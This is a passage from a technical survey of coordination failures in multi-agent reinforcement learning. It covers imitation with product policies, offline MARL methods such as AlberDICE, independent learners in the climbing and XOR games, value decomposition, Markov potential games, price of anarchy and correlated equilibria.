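| Permutation game, four players | Copies the marginals: 3.42 bits, 9% success | Plays one solution: 4.58 bits, 100% success |

The policy that always succeeds in the permutation game has the larger divergence, so it is a mistake to compare the two divergences or to treat either as a measure of coordination. The policy that copies the marginals reproduces each agent's individual behaviour but often fails, while the other always succeeds but plays only one of the 24 solutions. The second policy could be as useless as the first for a traffic simulator that has to show the full range of human driving.

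Minimising the reverse divergence, D(Q ‖ P), is also harder in practice. Behaviour cloning needs only recorded samples, whereas minimising D(Q ‖ P) requires estimating the probability, under the data distribution, of each joint action the policy proposes, and therefore a model of that joint distribution.

### Information that an agent lacks

So far the agents have all seen the same state. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, extend the calculation to agents with private observations. Let X be everything that the agents know between them when they act, Xᵢ the part that agent i knows and X₋ᵢ the rest. The smallest forward divergence that any product policy can reach, averaged over X, is

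TC(A | X) + sum over i of I(Aᵢ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ)

TC(A | X) is the total correlation of the expert's actions given X. The conditional mutual information I(Aᵢ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ) measures how much the other agents' information would help to predict the expert's choice for agent i. Each agent's best policy copies the expert's action frequencies given what that agent knows, which is the policy behaviour cloning aims to learn.

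The XOR game with a coin that only agent 1 sees separates the two parts of the gap. Suppose the expert also sees the coin, and makes agent 1 copy it and agent 2 do the opposite. The coin then determines both actions, so the total correlation given the coin is zero. But agent 2 can't see the coin and lacks 1 bit of information, so the gap is 1 bit and cloned agents succeed half the time, as they do with the alternating data. Agent 1 could close this gap by telling agent 2 the coin's value. Ordinary messages about observations do not help with the alternating data, because there is nothing to report.

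### The corridor experiment

Vyaltsev and colleagues study multi-agent path finding, in which agents on a grid must each reach a goal without colliding. In their corridor experiment, two agents start at opposite ends of a passage one cell wide and have to swap places, with a single side cell where one of them can step aside. The training data contain two expert solutions, and a different agent yields in each. The solutions share exactly one state where either agent could still go first. In that state, the agents collide if both go and stall if both wait.

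The researchers trained four methods by imitation on these two solutions, five times each, and sampled 1,000 joint actions per run at the shared state. In three of them, LC-MAPF, MAGAT+ and HMAGAT, the agents exchange messages and then draw their actions separately. The fourth, Decentralized Master-Mind (DMM), is the researchers' own.

| Method | Valid joint actions |
|---|---|
| LC-MAPF | 49.9% |
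| MAGAT+ | 49.5% |
| HMAGAT | 50.3% |
| DMM, 4 rounds of refinement | 94.8% |
| DMM, 8 rounds | 99.6% |
| DMM, 12 rounds | 99.9% |

The results for the three methods with separate draws are almost exactly the 50 per cent that the total correlation of 1 bit implies. LC-MAPF uses four rounds of communication, so a lack of messages does not explain the failure.

In DMM, the messages include the agents' random choices. Each agent keeps an intent, which is a list of scores, one per action, and sets it at random at the start of every time step. The agents then refine their intents over several rounds:

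1. Each agent sends its current intent and a learned message to its neighbours, of which it can have up to 12 within five cells.
2. From its observation and the messages it receives, the agent's network computes a probability for each action.
3. The agent draws one action from those probabilities as a vote and moves its intent part of the way towards that vote.

After the last round, every agent takes the action with the highest score in its own intent. Agents choose in no fixed order and without first seeing each other's final actions. Agents that happen to lean towards compatible actions early on reinforce each other in later rounds, so the random votes coordinate their choices as a shared coin flip would.

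To teach the agents to use each other's votes, DMM randomly replaces some votes with the expert's actions during training. The probability of replacement starts at 1 and falls to 0.8. When it was allowed to fall to zero, DMM produced valid joint actions only about 50 per cent of the time, like the other methods. This is probably because the agents' own random votes give no information about which solution a training example shows, so the best prediction in every round is an even split. With expert votes mixed in, the messages indicate the solution and the network learns to follow them.

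### Results on larger maps

After imitation, Vyaltsev and colleagues fine-tuned DMM with reinforcement learning on the whole team's outcome. They tested it on 1,600 tasks from the MovingAI benchmark, which covers 32 maps with between 32 and 8,000 agents. The larger version of DMM solved 1,598 tasks, the most of any method. HMAGAT solved 1,576, and the best conventional search method, LG-LaCAM, solved 1,569.

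These figures give little evidence about independent sampling, because the learned methods ran with a collision shield, a program that uses every agent's position to change moves that would collide. HMAGAT samples each agent's action separately and still solved 98.5 per cent of the tasks with the same shield. A central safety layer can evidently correct most of the errors that independent sampling causes, but the system is then no longer decentralised.

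A second benchmark, POGEMA, tested the learned policies without a shield. On a warehouse map with 192 agents, the fine-tuned DMM succeeded in every task and LC-MAPF in 93.8 per cent. On city maps with 256 agents, the rates were 92.2 and 80.5 per cent. The fine-tuned DMM had extra reinforcement learning, so refinement does not account for the whole difference. The imitation-only DMM is a cleaner comparison because it shares LC-MAPF's architecture and training data. It also generally did better than LC-MAPF, but in some settings only slightly. Ties as exact as the one in the corridor are presumably rare on ordinary maps.

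### Joint actions that the data never contained

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment, which suits problems where experiments are dangerous or expensive, such as driving. Its main hazard is that it may badly misestimate the value of actions outside the data, and it gathers no new experience to correct the error. Most algorithms therefore penalise departures from recorded behaviour. With several agents, a joint action may be missing from the data even when each agent's individual action appears in it.

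*AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three records from the XOR game: (0, 0) with reward 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) with reward 1. Each agent plays 0 two-thirds of the time. An agent that expects its partner to keep doing so values playing 1 at ⅔ and playing 0 at ⅓. Both agents therefore play 1, which produces (1, 1), the only combination missing from the data. Removing the failed record does not solve the problem, because behaviour cloning on the two successes gives the product of the marginals, which plays (1, 1) a quarter of the time.

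A common safeguard is to penalise each agent for departing from its own recorded behaviour. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition*, argue that this misleads the agents whenever the data contain several joint solutions. Their example has n agents and two solutions, all 0s and all 1s. If each agent copies its own marginal distribution, the joint policy is spread evenly over 2ⁿ combinations, only two of which are in the data. With ten agents, 99.8 per cent of the joint actions they choose would be absent from the data.

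The XOR game shows the problem with the penalty when the data is split evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0). We can measure the reverse divergence of three policies in two ways, either from the joint data or by summing each agent's divergence from its own marginal.

| Policy | Penalty from the joint data | Sum of per-agent penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Always (0, 1) | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Always (1, 1) | infinite | 2 bits |
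| Both toss fair coins | infinite | 0 |

The per-agent penalty is the same for a recorded solution as for a combination of actions that never occurred, and it is lower for random play than for either. A value function could compensate for this if the data included failures, but expert-only data contain none.

### AlberDICE and the bridge experiment

AlberDICE penalises moving away from the recorded joint actions and still ends with a product policy. It updates one agent at a time while the others' current policies stay fixed. Before each update, it resamples the data to favour records in which the other agents' actions are likely under their current policies. It then looks for the agent's best policy under the joint penalty. This requires a model of how the recorded actions depend on one another, which AlberDICE fits beforehand and needs only during training.

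Matsunaga and colleagues prove that, in small problems with exact updates, the procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, though they acknowledge that it need not be the best equilibrium. Qiao and colleagues object that AlberDICE penalises each agent on its own marginal and so assumes independence. This seems to be a misreading, because the formula they cite multiplies agent i's marginal by the distribution of the others' actions given agent i's action, which gives the joint distribution.

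Matsunaga and colleagues tested AlberDICE on a harder version of the Bridge game, in which both agents start on the bridge and must first move in the same direction, left or right. One dataset has 500 episodes of optimal play that mix the two solutions. The other adds 500 episodes of random play. The table gives average returns over five training runs, and returns closer to zero are better.

| | Optimal data | Optimal and random data |
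|---|---|---|
| Average return in the data | −1.26 | −4.56 |
| Behaviour cloning | −2.21 | −5.88 |
| OMAR (each agent learns alone) | −6.01 | −6.01 |
| OptiDICE | −2.71 | −1.76 |
| AlberDICE | −1.27 | −1.29 |

Behaviour cloning did much worse than the flawless play it copied, though its results varied widely between runs. OptiDICE first identifies the best recorded joint actions and then clones them separately for each agent. When two joint actions are tied for best, the cloning step copies each agent's marginal action distribution and loses the coordination again. Only AlberDICE committed to one solution at the start.

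Avoiding unfamiliar joint actions is not enough for good results. On a StarCraft map where eight marines face nine, a joint action was flagged if it looked more unusual than 99.9 per cent of the recorded ones.

| Method | Unfamiliar joint actions | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| ICQ (value decomposition) | 54.7% | 12% |
| OMAR | 16.5% | 45% |
| AlberDICE | 4.8% | 67% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.1% | 48% |

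Behaviour cloning rarely chose joint actions outside the data, but it won fewer battles than AlberDICE because it did not try to improve on what it copied. The detector flagged 0.1 per cent of its joint actions, the same rate that the threshold would give for the recorded actions. The agents' recorded choices on this map were therefore either close to independent or dependent in ways that the detector missed.

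### Best responses to recorded partners

Offline learning can fail even when each agent commits to one action and knows the reward function perfectly. In many algorithms, including MADDPG, each agent improves its policy against its partners' actions in the data. Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024) examine this in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* with a game in which agents x and y each choose a number and both receive the product, which is positive when the signs agree.

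The gradient for agent x is the average of y's recorded actions, and the gradient for agent y is the average of x's. In one dataset, with actions spread evenly between −1 and 1, x's average happened to be −0.02 and y's was 0.04. Training therefore pushed x upwards and y downwards from any starting point, and the reward became more and more negative. When the agents could collect fresh data, learning from older experience led them along worse paths, but they always found the high rewards eventually.

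More varied data can make this worse. In the Twin Peaks game, the reward is −(x² + y²) − 4x²y² + 5xy, which reaches its maximum of 0.56 when both agents play 0.61 or both play −0.61. If all the data are exactly at the positive peak, the agents learn to play 0.61. If the data are centred on that peak with a standard deviation of 1, then according to the formula that Tilbury and colleagues derive, the agents learn to play 0.24, where the reward is 0.15.

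They propose sampling recorded joint actions more often when those actions are close to what the agents would do now. In Twin Peaks, this led the agents to the optimum for every spread of data they tried. They caution that most of their analysis concerns games with two agents, no states and a known reward. *CODA* (2026) addresses a similar problem, that a fixed dataset does not change as the agents' joint policy changes, by using a diffusion model to generate new training episodes that fit the current policy. Qiao and colleagues model each agent's recorded action given the actions of the agents before it, so that the penalties pull all the agents towards the same solution.

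### Data from agents that acted independently

Factorisation does less harm if the recorded agents acted independently. In *Partial Action Replacement*, Jin and Montana (2025) study methods that change only some agents' actions in a record. They prove that if a product policy produced the data, distribution shift grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of agents whose actions change.

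How the methods compare also depends on the layout of the task. In Matsunaga and colleagues' simulated warehouses with six robots, OMAR scored 16.1 and AlberDICE 15.7 on a map with wide passages, a difference within the margin of error. On a map with more narrow passages, where robots block one another more easily, OMAR scored 8.4 and AlberDICE 9.7.

Even when the recorded actions are independent, agents may fail to learn to coordinate. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) describes a game in which two agents earn 1 for going in the same direction and 0 otherwise. In each of its three datasets the agents chose their directions independently, so the total correlation is zero, and a central value function can easily learn the values of all four joint actions. In the neutral dataset both agents go left or right equally often,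 so neither has a reason to prefer one direction. In the unfavourable dataset, agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right three-quarters of the time each, and their average reward is about 0.375. If each agent learned the best response to its recorded partner, agent 1 would switch to right and agent 2 to left, and they would always earn 0.

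## Independent training in cooperative and potential games

Agents that learn from logged data can miscoordinate because each responds to behaviour its partners no longer follow. Agents that keep playing together collect fresh data, so they can detect when a combination of actions fails. Even so, agents that train independently often settle on a product policy with a much lower return than the best one.

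### How an independent learner updates

The simplest independent learner uses Q-learning. In a one-step game, agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(aᵢ) of the reward for each of its own actions. After taking action aᵢ and receiving reward r, it moves that estimate part of the way towards r:

Qᵢ(aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(aᵢ) + λ × [r − Qᵢ(aᵢ)]

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. With several states, the agent moves its estimate towards r plus γ times its highest estimate in the next state. The agent does not record what the other agents did, so each estimate is an average over their actions, weighted by how often they took them.

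Claus and Boutilier start with a game in which two agents each choose one of two actions and earn 10 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. While both choose at random, each agent's estimates for both actions approach 5, so neither has a reason to prefer one. The agents coordinate only once they start to favour the action with the higher estimate. A chance difference in the estimates then makes one agent choose an action more often, which raises the value of that action for the other. In simulations the agents coordinated quickly and reached each of the two matching pairs in about half of 100 trials.

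Claus and Boutilier also tried agents that see their partner's actions and learn a value for every combination of actions. These did only slightly better. They learned which combinations gave a reward of 10, but each agent still had to choose its own action by averaging those values over the actions it expected its partner to take.

In games with several states, the transition probabilities an agent faces also shift as its partners learn. Jiang and Lu (2022), in *I2Q*, point out that this problem remains whether the agent learns from stored experience or only from its latest experience. Stored transitions reflect an average of its partners' past policies, so they are out of date. The latest transitions are current, but the probabilities will change again after the next update. The standard proof that Q-learning converges assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it does not apply in either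 case.

### When all agents change at once

Suppose both agents in the XOR game always play 0. Each would do best to switch to 1 if the other kept playing 0. If only one switches, they solve the game. If both switch, they get a reward of 0 again and each would do best to switch back if the other kept playing 1, so they can continue like this forever.

Smaller steps can break the cycle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, warn that agents may miscoordinate if they jump straight to their best responses. In their algorithm, each agent moves only a fraction η of the way towards its best response. Suppose η = 0.1 in the XOR game, and the agents initially play 0 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7. Both start to shift towards 1. After four updates the probabilities are 0.59 and 0.46, and agent 1's best response is now 0, while agent 2's is still 1. From then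 on they converge to (0, 1). Because the steps were small, agent 1 could respond to agent 2's change before completing its own.

The same difficulty appears in deep reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm, takes several gradient steps on each batch of data. The batch comes from the old policy, so PPO weights each recorded action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO clips this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the policy further on the same batch does not increase the objective.

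For a product policy, the probability ratio of a joint action is the product of the agents' ratios, ρ₁ × … × ρₙ. In the usual multi-agent version of PPO, each agent clips only its own ratio and treats the others as if they still followed their old policies. If ten agents each make their recorded action 20 per cent more likely, the joint action becomes 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as likely. Small changes to each agent's policy can therefore produce a large change in the joint policy in a single update.

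An alternative is to put the joint ratio into every agent's update. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, show why this becomes unstable in large teams. Let χᵢ² be the variance of agent i's ratio under the old policy. The agents act independently, so

variance of the joint ratio = (1 + χ₁²) × … × (1 + χₙ²) − 1

If every χᵢ² is 0.01, the variance of the joint ratio is about 0.1 with 10 agents and 1.7 with 100. PPO then clips many of the joint ratios and loses much of the information in the batch. Zhao and Li recommend that each agent use only its own ratio and account for the others through the advantage, which estimates how much better than average an action turned out. The advantage would include the rewards of all agents the action affects.

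Experiments on four families of small cooperative games compared joint and individual policy ratios. With ordinary learning rates, the joint ratio did as well as individual ratios for up to 160 agents and lost only 4 to 8 per cent of the return at 320. With a much higher learning rate and smaller batches, PPO clipped 20 to 45 per cent of the joint ratios in the largest teams and none of the individual ones. On a simulated traffic network with 196 signals, the joint ratio failed even at standard settings.

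Zhao and Li go further and claim that the joint ratio has no benefit. Their proof covers only the first gradient step on a batch, when every ratio is still 1 and the two methods have the same expected gradient up to a constant factor. In later steps, only the joint ratio corrects for changes in the partners' policies. In the XOR example with both agents playing 0, updates with individual ratios keep moving both agents towards 1, however the other's policy has changed since the batch was collected. Individual ratios are still the better choice for large teams because the joint ratio's correction is so noisy, but they don't solve the problem of simultaneous change, and small steps only reduce its effect.

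Updating the agents one after another addresses the problem directly. HAPPO, an algorithm from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, weights each agent's update with the ratios of the agents already updated. In the XOR game, agent 2's update would then account for agent 1's switch to 1, and agent 2 would stay at 0. However, the agents have to wait for one another and share their ratios during training.

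### The climbing game

Agents that never cycle may still converge to a poor solution. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has one good joint action surrounded by penalties, and both agents receive the same reward:

| | A plays 0 | A plays 1 | A plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B plays 1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B plays 2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, both agents explore roughly at random. Against such a partner, their average rewards are:

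| Own action | Agent A's average | Agent B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| 1 | −7.67 | −5.67 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 1.67 |

Both agents prefer action 2 and earn 5. This is not an equilibrium, because B would earn 6 by switching to 1 while A stays at 2. Once B plays 1, A earns most by also playing 1, and they earn 7. Neither can then gain by switching alone, so they stay there and never reach 11. *QSIM* (2026), which tests a newer algorithm on a transposed version of the game, wrongly lists the outcome corresponding to both agents playing 2 as a local optimum.

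How far the agents climb depends on how much they explore. Suppose each agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise takes its preferred action. From the starting point of 5, B switches to action 1 only when ε is below 12 per cent, because at higher rates the risk of −30 outweighs the gain of 1. For the same reason, A then switches to action 1 only when ε is below about 8 per cent. Neither agent prefers action 0 at any exploration rate along this path.

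The optimum is nevertheless stable. If both agents favoured action 0, they would keep doing so at any exploration rate below about 52 per cent. But it is hard to reach when B mostly plays 1, because A would move to action 0 only if B played 0 more than 77 per cent of the time and 1 otherwise.

Researchers call this error relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by its average reward over its partners' current behaviour, so it prefers an action that does tolerably with many partners to one that does very well only with the right partner. Claus and Boutilier varied the severity of the problem in a second game. Both agents receive 10 if they both play 0 or both play 2, and 2 if they both play 1. If one plays 0 and the other plays 2, they receive a penalty k, and every other combination gives 0. With a partner that chooses uniformly at random, actions 0 and 2 average (10 + k)/3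 and action 1 averages 2/3, so the safe action looks better whenever k is below −8. In the simulations, the agents reached one of the good solutions less often as the penalty grew.

One remedy is for each agent to be optimistic and value each action by the best reward it could bring with a suitable partner. In the climbing game, these best rewards are 11, 7 and 6 for agent A's actions and 11, 7 and 5 for agent B's, so both choose action 0. Jiang and Lu's I2Q extends this idea to games with many steps, and agents still don't see each other's actions. Each agent learns the value of moving from one state to the next, and assumes its partners will act so that its own action leads to the best possible next state. If the environment is deterministic and has a single optimal joint policy, the agents converge to that policy. Ordinary independent Q-learners did not reach the optimum on 100 random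 games with three to six stages.

Optimism can mislead an agent when outcomes are random, because the agent cannot tell whether a good outcome came from its partner's choice or from luck. Jiang and Lu prove that their method's error is small when the best next state is also a likely one, but otherwise the error may be large. Hysteretic and lenient Q-learning are less optimistic, giving bad outcomes less weight instead of ignoring them, but neither has a convergence guarantee.

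### Value decomposition

Value-decomposition methods, which train centrally on the shared reward, build the joint value Q(s, a) out of one function Qᵢ per agent, and each agent later acts on its own function alone. The individual-global-max condition, or IGM, requires that the agents' separate best choices make up the best joint choice:

best joint actions under Q = (best actions under Q₁) × … × (best actions under Qₙ)

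The value-decomposition network (VDN) satisfies the individual-global-max (IGM) condition by adding the individual values together. QMIX allows any function that never decreases when an individual value increases, and QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

Central training does not by itself cure relative overgeneralisation. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, work out what the additive method learns when the agents collected the data independently and their observations reveal the state. Apart from a term that doesn't affect the agent's choice, its value is

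Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = average value of aᵢ over the others' recorded actions − (n − 1)/n × average value of all recorded joint actions

In the additive method, an agent's preferred action depends only on its payoffs averaged over the others' actions, which is the same average an independent learner uses. With uniform data from the climbing game, the method gives the joint action (2, 2) a value of 8.8 when its payoff is 5, and gives (0, 0) a value of −9.2 when its payoff is 11. QMIX can't represent this game either, because A's ranking of its own actions depends on what B does. The full IGM class can, since the game has only one best joint action. Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that Q-learning with that class converges to the optimum, whereas the additive version may diverge. Training on data from the current policy makes the additive version more stable near the optimum.

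Fu and colleagues prove that even the full IGM class cannot represent the XOR game. Suppose Q equals the payoff, so that the best joint actions are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Agent 1 plays 0 in one of them and 1 in the other, so under IGM both of its actions must be best under Q₁. The same holds for agent 2 and Q₂. IGM then makes all four joint actions best, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have a payoff of 0. This is a contradiction, so no choice of Q₁ and Q₂ satisfies IGM. Fu and colleagues also fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the payoffs with all four joint actions weighted equally, and in six runs none of the methods brought the error to zero.

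The proof applies IGM to every best joint action. Under a looser reading, in which the agents' choices need only form one of the best joint actions, a flexible enough function could represent the payoffs. Agents can also play well with inaccurate values. If Q₁ is ½ for action 0 and Q₂ is ½ for action 1, and both are 0 otherwise, their sum is wrong for three of the four joint actions, yet the agents choose (0, 1) and earn 1. But training on uniform data doesn't produce these values, because the best additive fit gives every joint action a value of ½, so neither agent has a reason to prefer one action over the other.

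Policy gradient with separate policies does solve the XOR game. Let the agents play 0 with probabilities ½ + u and ½ + v. Their expected reward is then

½ − 2uv

The gradient is −2v for agent 1 and −2u for agent 2, so u − v grows and u + v shrinks. One agent ends up always playing 0 and the other always playing 1. If u exactly equals v at the start, both agents instead move towards probability ½ and earn ½. A shared policy fails because it keeps u equal to v.

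If both agents start at exactly ½, both gradients are zero, so agents that use exact gradients never move. *Learning in Games* (Foster, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem for two players who each pick one of two bins and incur a loss equal to the number of players in their bin. If they start by choosing uniformly at random and learn from expected losses, they keep choosing at random forever. Noise from sampled actions moves them away from this point, and the proof by Fu and colleagues relies on such noise. Agents trained with exact gradients should therefore start with slightly different policies.

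### Markov potential games

The XOR game works well with gradients because both agents climb the same function. This can also happen when the agents' rewards differ. A Markov game is a Markov potential game if there is a single function Φ, the potential, such that whenever one agent changes its policy and the others do not,

change in that agent's expected return = change in Φ

This condition must hold for every agent, every starting state and every combination of policies. In a cooperative game, Φ is the common return. The main examples in which agents have different rewards are congestion games, where agents choose resources such as roads or machines and the cost of each resource depends on how many agents use it. According to *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu et al., 2023), a game can be a potential game in every state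 and still fail to be a Markov potential game as a whole, so checking each state separately isn't enough.

For each agent, the gradient of its own return equals the gradient of Φ with respect to its own policy. When all agents follow their own gradients, they are therefore performing ordinary gradient ascent on Φ, and with small enough steps Φ keeps rising even though everyone moves at once. The steps may have to be very small. In a one-step game with n agents and rewards between 0 and 1, Sun and colleagues guarantee that Φ rises if the step size is below 1/√n. With many steps, the size they use is

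(1 − γ)² / (2√n × φ)

where φ is the largest value the potential can take in a single step. For 100 agents, γ = 0.99 and φ = 1, this is 0.000005.

Several groups have proved that independent learners in these games converge to a Nash equilibrium, under different assumptions about what the agents know. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, consider ordinary policy gradient with softmax policies, which give each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a learned score. The limit is a Nash equilibrium if the agents have exact gradients, every state has some chance of being visited and the scores converge. This result gives no convergence rate. Earlier work on other versions of policy gradient, also with exact gradients, reached an exploitability of ε within order 1/ε² iterations.

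Natural policy gradient improves on this rate. In its independent form, each agent multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential factor that grows with the action's average advantage, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Sun and colleagues prove that it takes order 1/ε iterations. If one wants a tenth of the exploitability, an algorithm of order 1/ε² needs about 100 times as many iterations, and one of order 1/ε needs 10 times as many. Their proof needs several conditions:

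- Each agent knows exactly how good each of its actions is against the others' current policies.
- Every state has some chance of being visited, whatever the policies.
- The points at which learning can stop are isolated from one another.
- In the limit, each agent's best action is better than its next best by a fixed margin.

The guarantee covers exploitability averaged over all of training, and the faster rate holds only after a finite but unspecified number of iterations. The constants may also be very large. One of them can become arbitrarily large if an agent at some point gives almost no probability to its best action. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the margin between the best and next-best actions did not vanish, and natural policy gradient was the fastest of the methods they tried on a congestion game with eight agents.

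Agents without exact values have to estimate them from samples, which takes far longer. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, studies agents that see the state and their own costs but not each other's actions. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, his bound on the average exploitability shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) with training length T. If they update after every step, it shrinks as T^(−2/15). Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 0.1 when T is about 10,000 in the first setting and 30 million in the second.

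His results also cover games that have only an approximate potential, where an agent's gain may differ from the change in Φ by up to α. The agents then approach an equilibrium to within an error that depends on α, the bias in their estimates and how strongly a single agent can affect the transitions. This makes the theory more relevant to real systems, since few have an exact potential.

### Equilibria that are far from optimal

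All these theorems guarantee a Nash equilibrium, which need not be good. In the climbing game, the common reward is itself a potential, and agents that settle on the joint action with reward 7 have zero exploitability. The exact-gradient theorems also allow two XOR agents to start with probability ½ on each action and stay there forever, earning half the possible reward.

When agents' rewards differ, even the joint action that maximises the potential may be a poor outcome. Suppose two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Two who choose stag get 4 each, and one who chooses stag alone gets nothing. A potential for this game is 1 when both choose stag, 0 when they differ and 3 when both choose hare. Learning that maximises the potential therefore leaves each hunter with 3 instead of 4. Hare is also the better choice against a partner who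 picks at random, with an average reward of 3 compared with 2 for stag. This makes hare-hare the risk-dominant equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners with some noise select it over the one with higher rewards.

The price of anarchy measures how much a team can lose in this way. When agents receive rewards, it is the total return at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the best total return of any product policy, so it is at most 1. It is ½ in the XOR game, because in the worst equilibrium both agents toss fair coins. It is 5/16 in the climbing game, where the worst equilibrium has both agents playing 0 with probability 5/16 and 2 otherwise, for an average return of 3.4. Learners are unlikely to stay at this mixed equilibrium, so 5/16 is pessimistic. The ratio for the equilibrium they reach is 7/11.

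In cooperative games generally, the reward at an equilibrium can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal reward. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the safe equilibrium gives a reward of 2 and the optimal ones give 10. If the safe equilibrium gave 0.01 instead, it would still be an equilibrium, and the ratio would be 0.001.

A lower limit does exist for games that satisfy a smoothness condition. Write U(π) for the sum of all agents' returns under the product policy π. Chen and colleagues call a Markov game (α, β)-smooth if, for any two product policies π and π*,

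sum over i of Uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) ≥ α × U(π*) − β × U(π)

(This α is unrelated to Etesami's.) Each term on the left is what agent i gets when it alone switches from π to its part of π*. Now let π be a Nash equilibrium and π* the best product policy. No agent gains by switching alone, so U(π) is at least as large as the sum on the left, and therefore at least α × U(π*) − β × U(π). Rearranging gives

U(π) / U(π*) ≥ α / (1 + β)

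The XOR game satisfies the condition with α = β = ½. The bound is then 1/3, which is valid but lower than the true value of ½.

Chen and colleagues also tested how close learners come to the best total reward in a coordination game with two, three and five agents. Natural policy gradient with all agents updating at once came closest. A version that updates only the agent with the most to gain came second, although their theoretical guarantee covers only that version.

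The condition is hard to check in practice because it involves the long-run returns of every pair of policies. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler test for games in which each agent's state depends only on its own actions and each agent chooses its actions based on its own state, as with robots that move separately but share a task. In these games, checking an inequality of the same kind on the rewards at each step is enough.

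But checking the price of anarchy at each step is not enough. In their counterexample, two agents choose X or Y once and then receive a common reward in each of the next two steps.

| Choices | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One X, one Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first reward alone has a price of anarchy of ½, and the second alone has one of 1. Under the total reward, the game has an equilibrium in which each agent plays X with probability ¾ and earns 1.75 out of a possible 4. The price of anarchy of the whole game is 7/16, lower than at either step.

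The best-known bounds come from traffic routing, where drivers have costs instead of rewards. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, so it is at least 1. Foster and colleagues give the standard figures for roads with affine costs, which rise in a straight line with traffic. The worst equilibrium costs at most 5/2 times the optimum when each driver makes up a noticeable part of the traffic (the atomic case), and at most 4/3 times the optimum when there is a continuum of individually negligible drivers (the non-atomic case).

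In a simple example that reaches 4/3, a stream of drivers can take a wide road that always takes one unit of time, or a narrow road whose travel time equals the fraction of drivers on it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the average travel time is 1. If half the drivers took the wide road, the average would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

These bounds apply even if the drivers never reach an equilibrium, as long as each driver learns with low regret, meaning that over time its average cost is close to that of the best fixed route in hindsight. Foster and colleagues show that many simple learning rules bring the average total cost close to the same bounds within relatively few rounds, even when the drivers see only the costs that result from the others' actual choices. With affine costs, the average total cost of independent learners on a road network is therefore at most slightly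 above 5/2 times the optimum once they have had time to learn.

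## Independent play when interests conflict

In a cooperative or potential game, agents all optimise the same function, so the main risk is that they settle on a poor local optimum. When their interests conflict, they have no common function to optimise, and a joint policy is stable only if no agent gains by deviating from it. Some stable joint policies are correlated, and agents who randomise independently may be unable to do as well. They lose nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, but a team playing against an opponent that adapts to it can lose most of the achievable reward.

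### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium requires agents to randomise separately. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, drops this requirement. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action from a distribution σ that everyone knows, and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying. For every agent i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative bᵢ,

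sum over a₋ᵢ of σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where uᵢ is agent i's reward. The recommendation gives the agent some information about what the others will do, and the condition must hold even when the agent uses that information.

A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less. Each agent decides whether to obey before it hears the recommendation, and its only alternative is to commit to one action bᵢ:

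sum over a of σ(a) × [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between coarse correlated and correlated equilibria. Suppose a mediator picks one of the six outcomes that are not ties, with equal probability, and tells each agent its own action. Both agents break even on average. An agent that ignored the mediator and always played the same action would also break even, because its opponent plays each action a third of the time, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But when an agent is told to play rock, its opponent will play paper or scissors. The agent would do better to play scissors, which beats paper and ties with scissors, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. With only two actions per agent, the two concepts coincide, because disobeying one of the recommendations amounts to always playing the other action.

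Agents can also correlate their actions without a mediator. In a one-step game, a public signal such as a traffic light is weaker than a mediator because it can only mix Nash equilibria. Once everyone has seen the signal, the agents act independently, so their policies after each outcome must form a Nash equilibrium. Agents that have trained together can also use their shared history of play, by drawing one past round at random and all playing the policies they had in that round.

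### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives agent 1's reward first.

| | Agent 2 swerves | Agent 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
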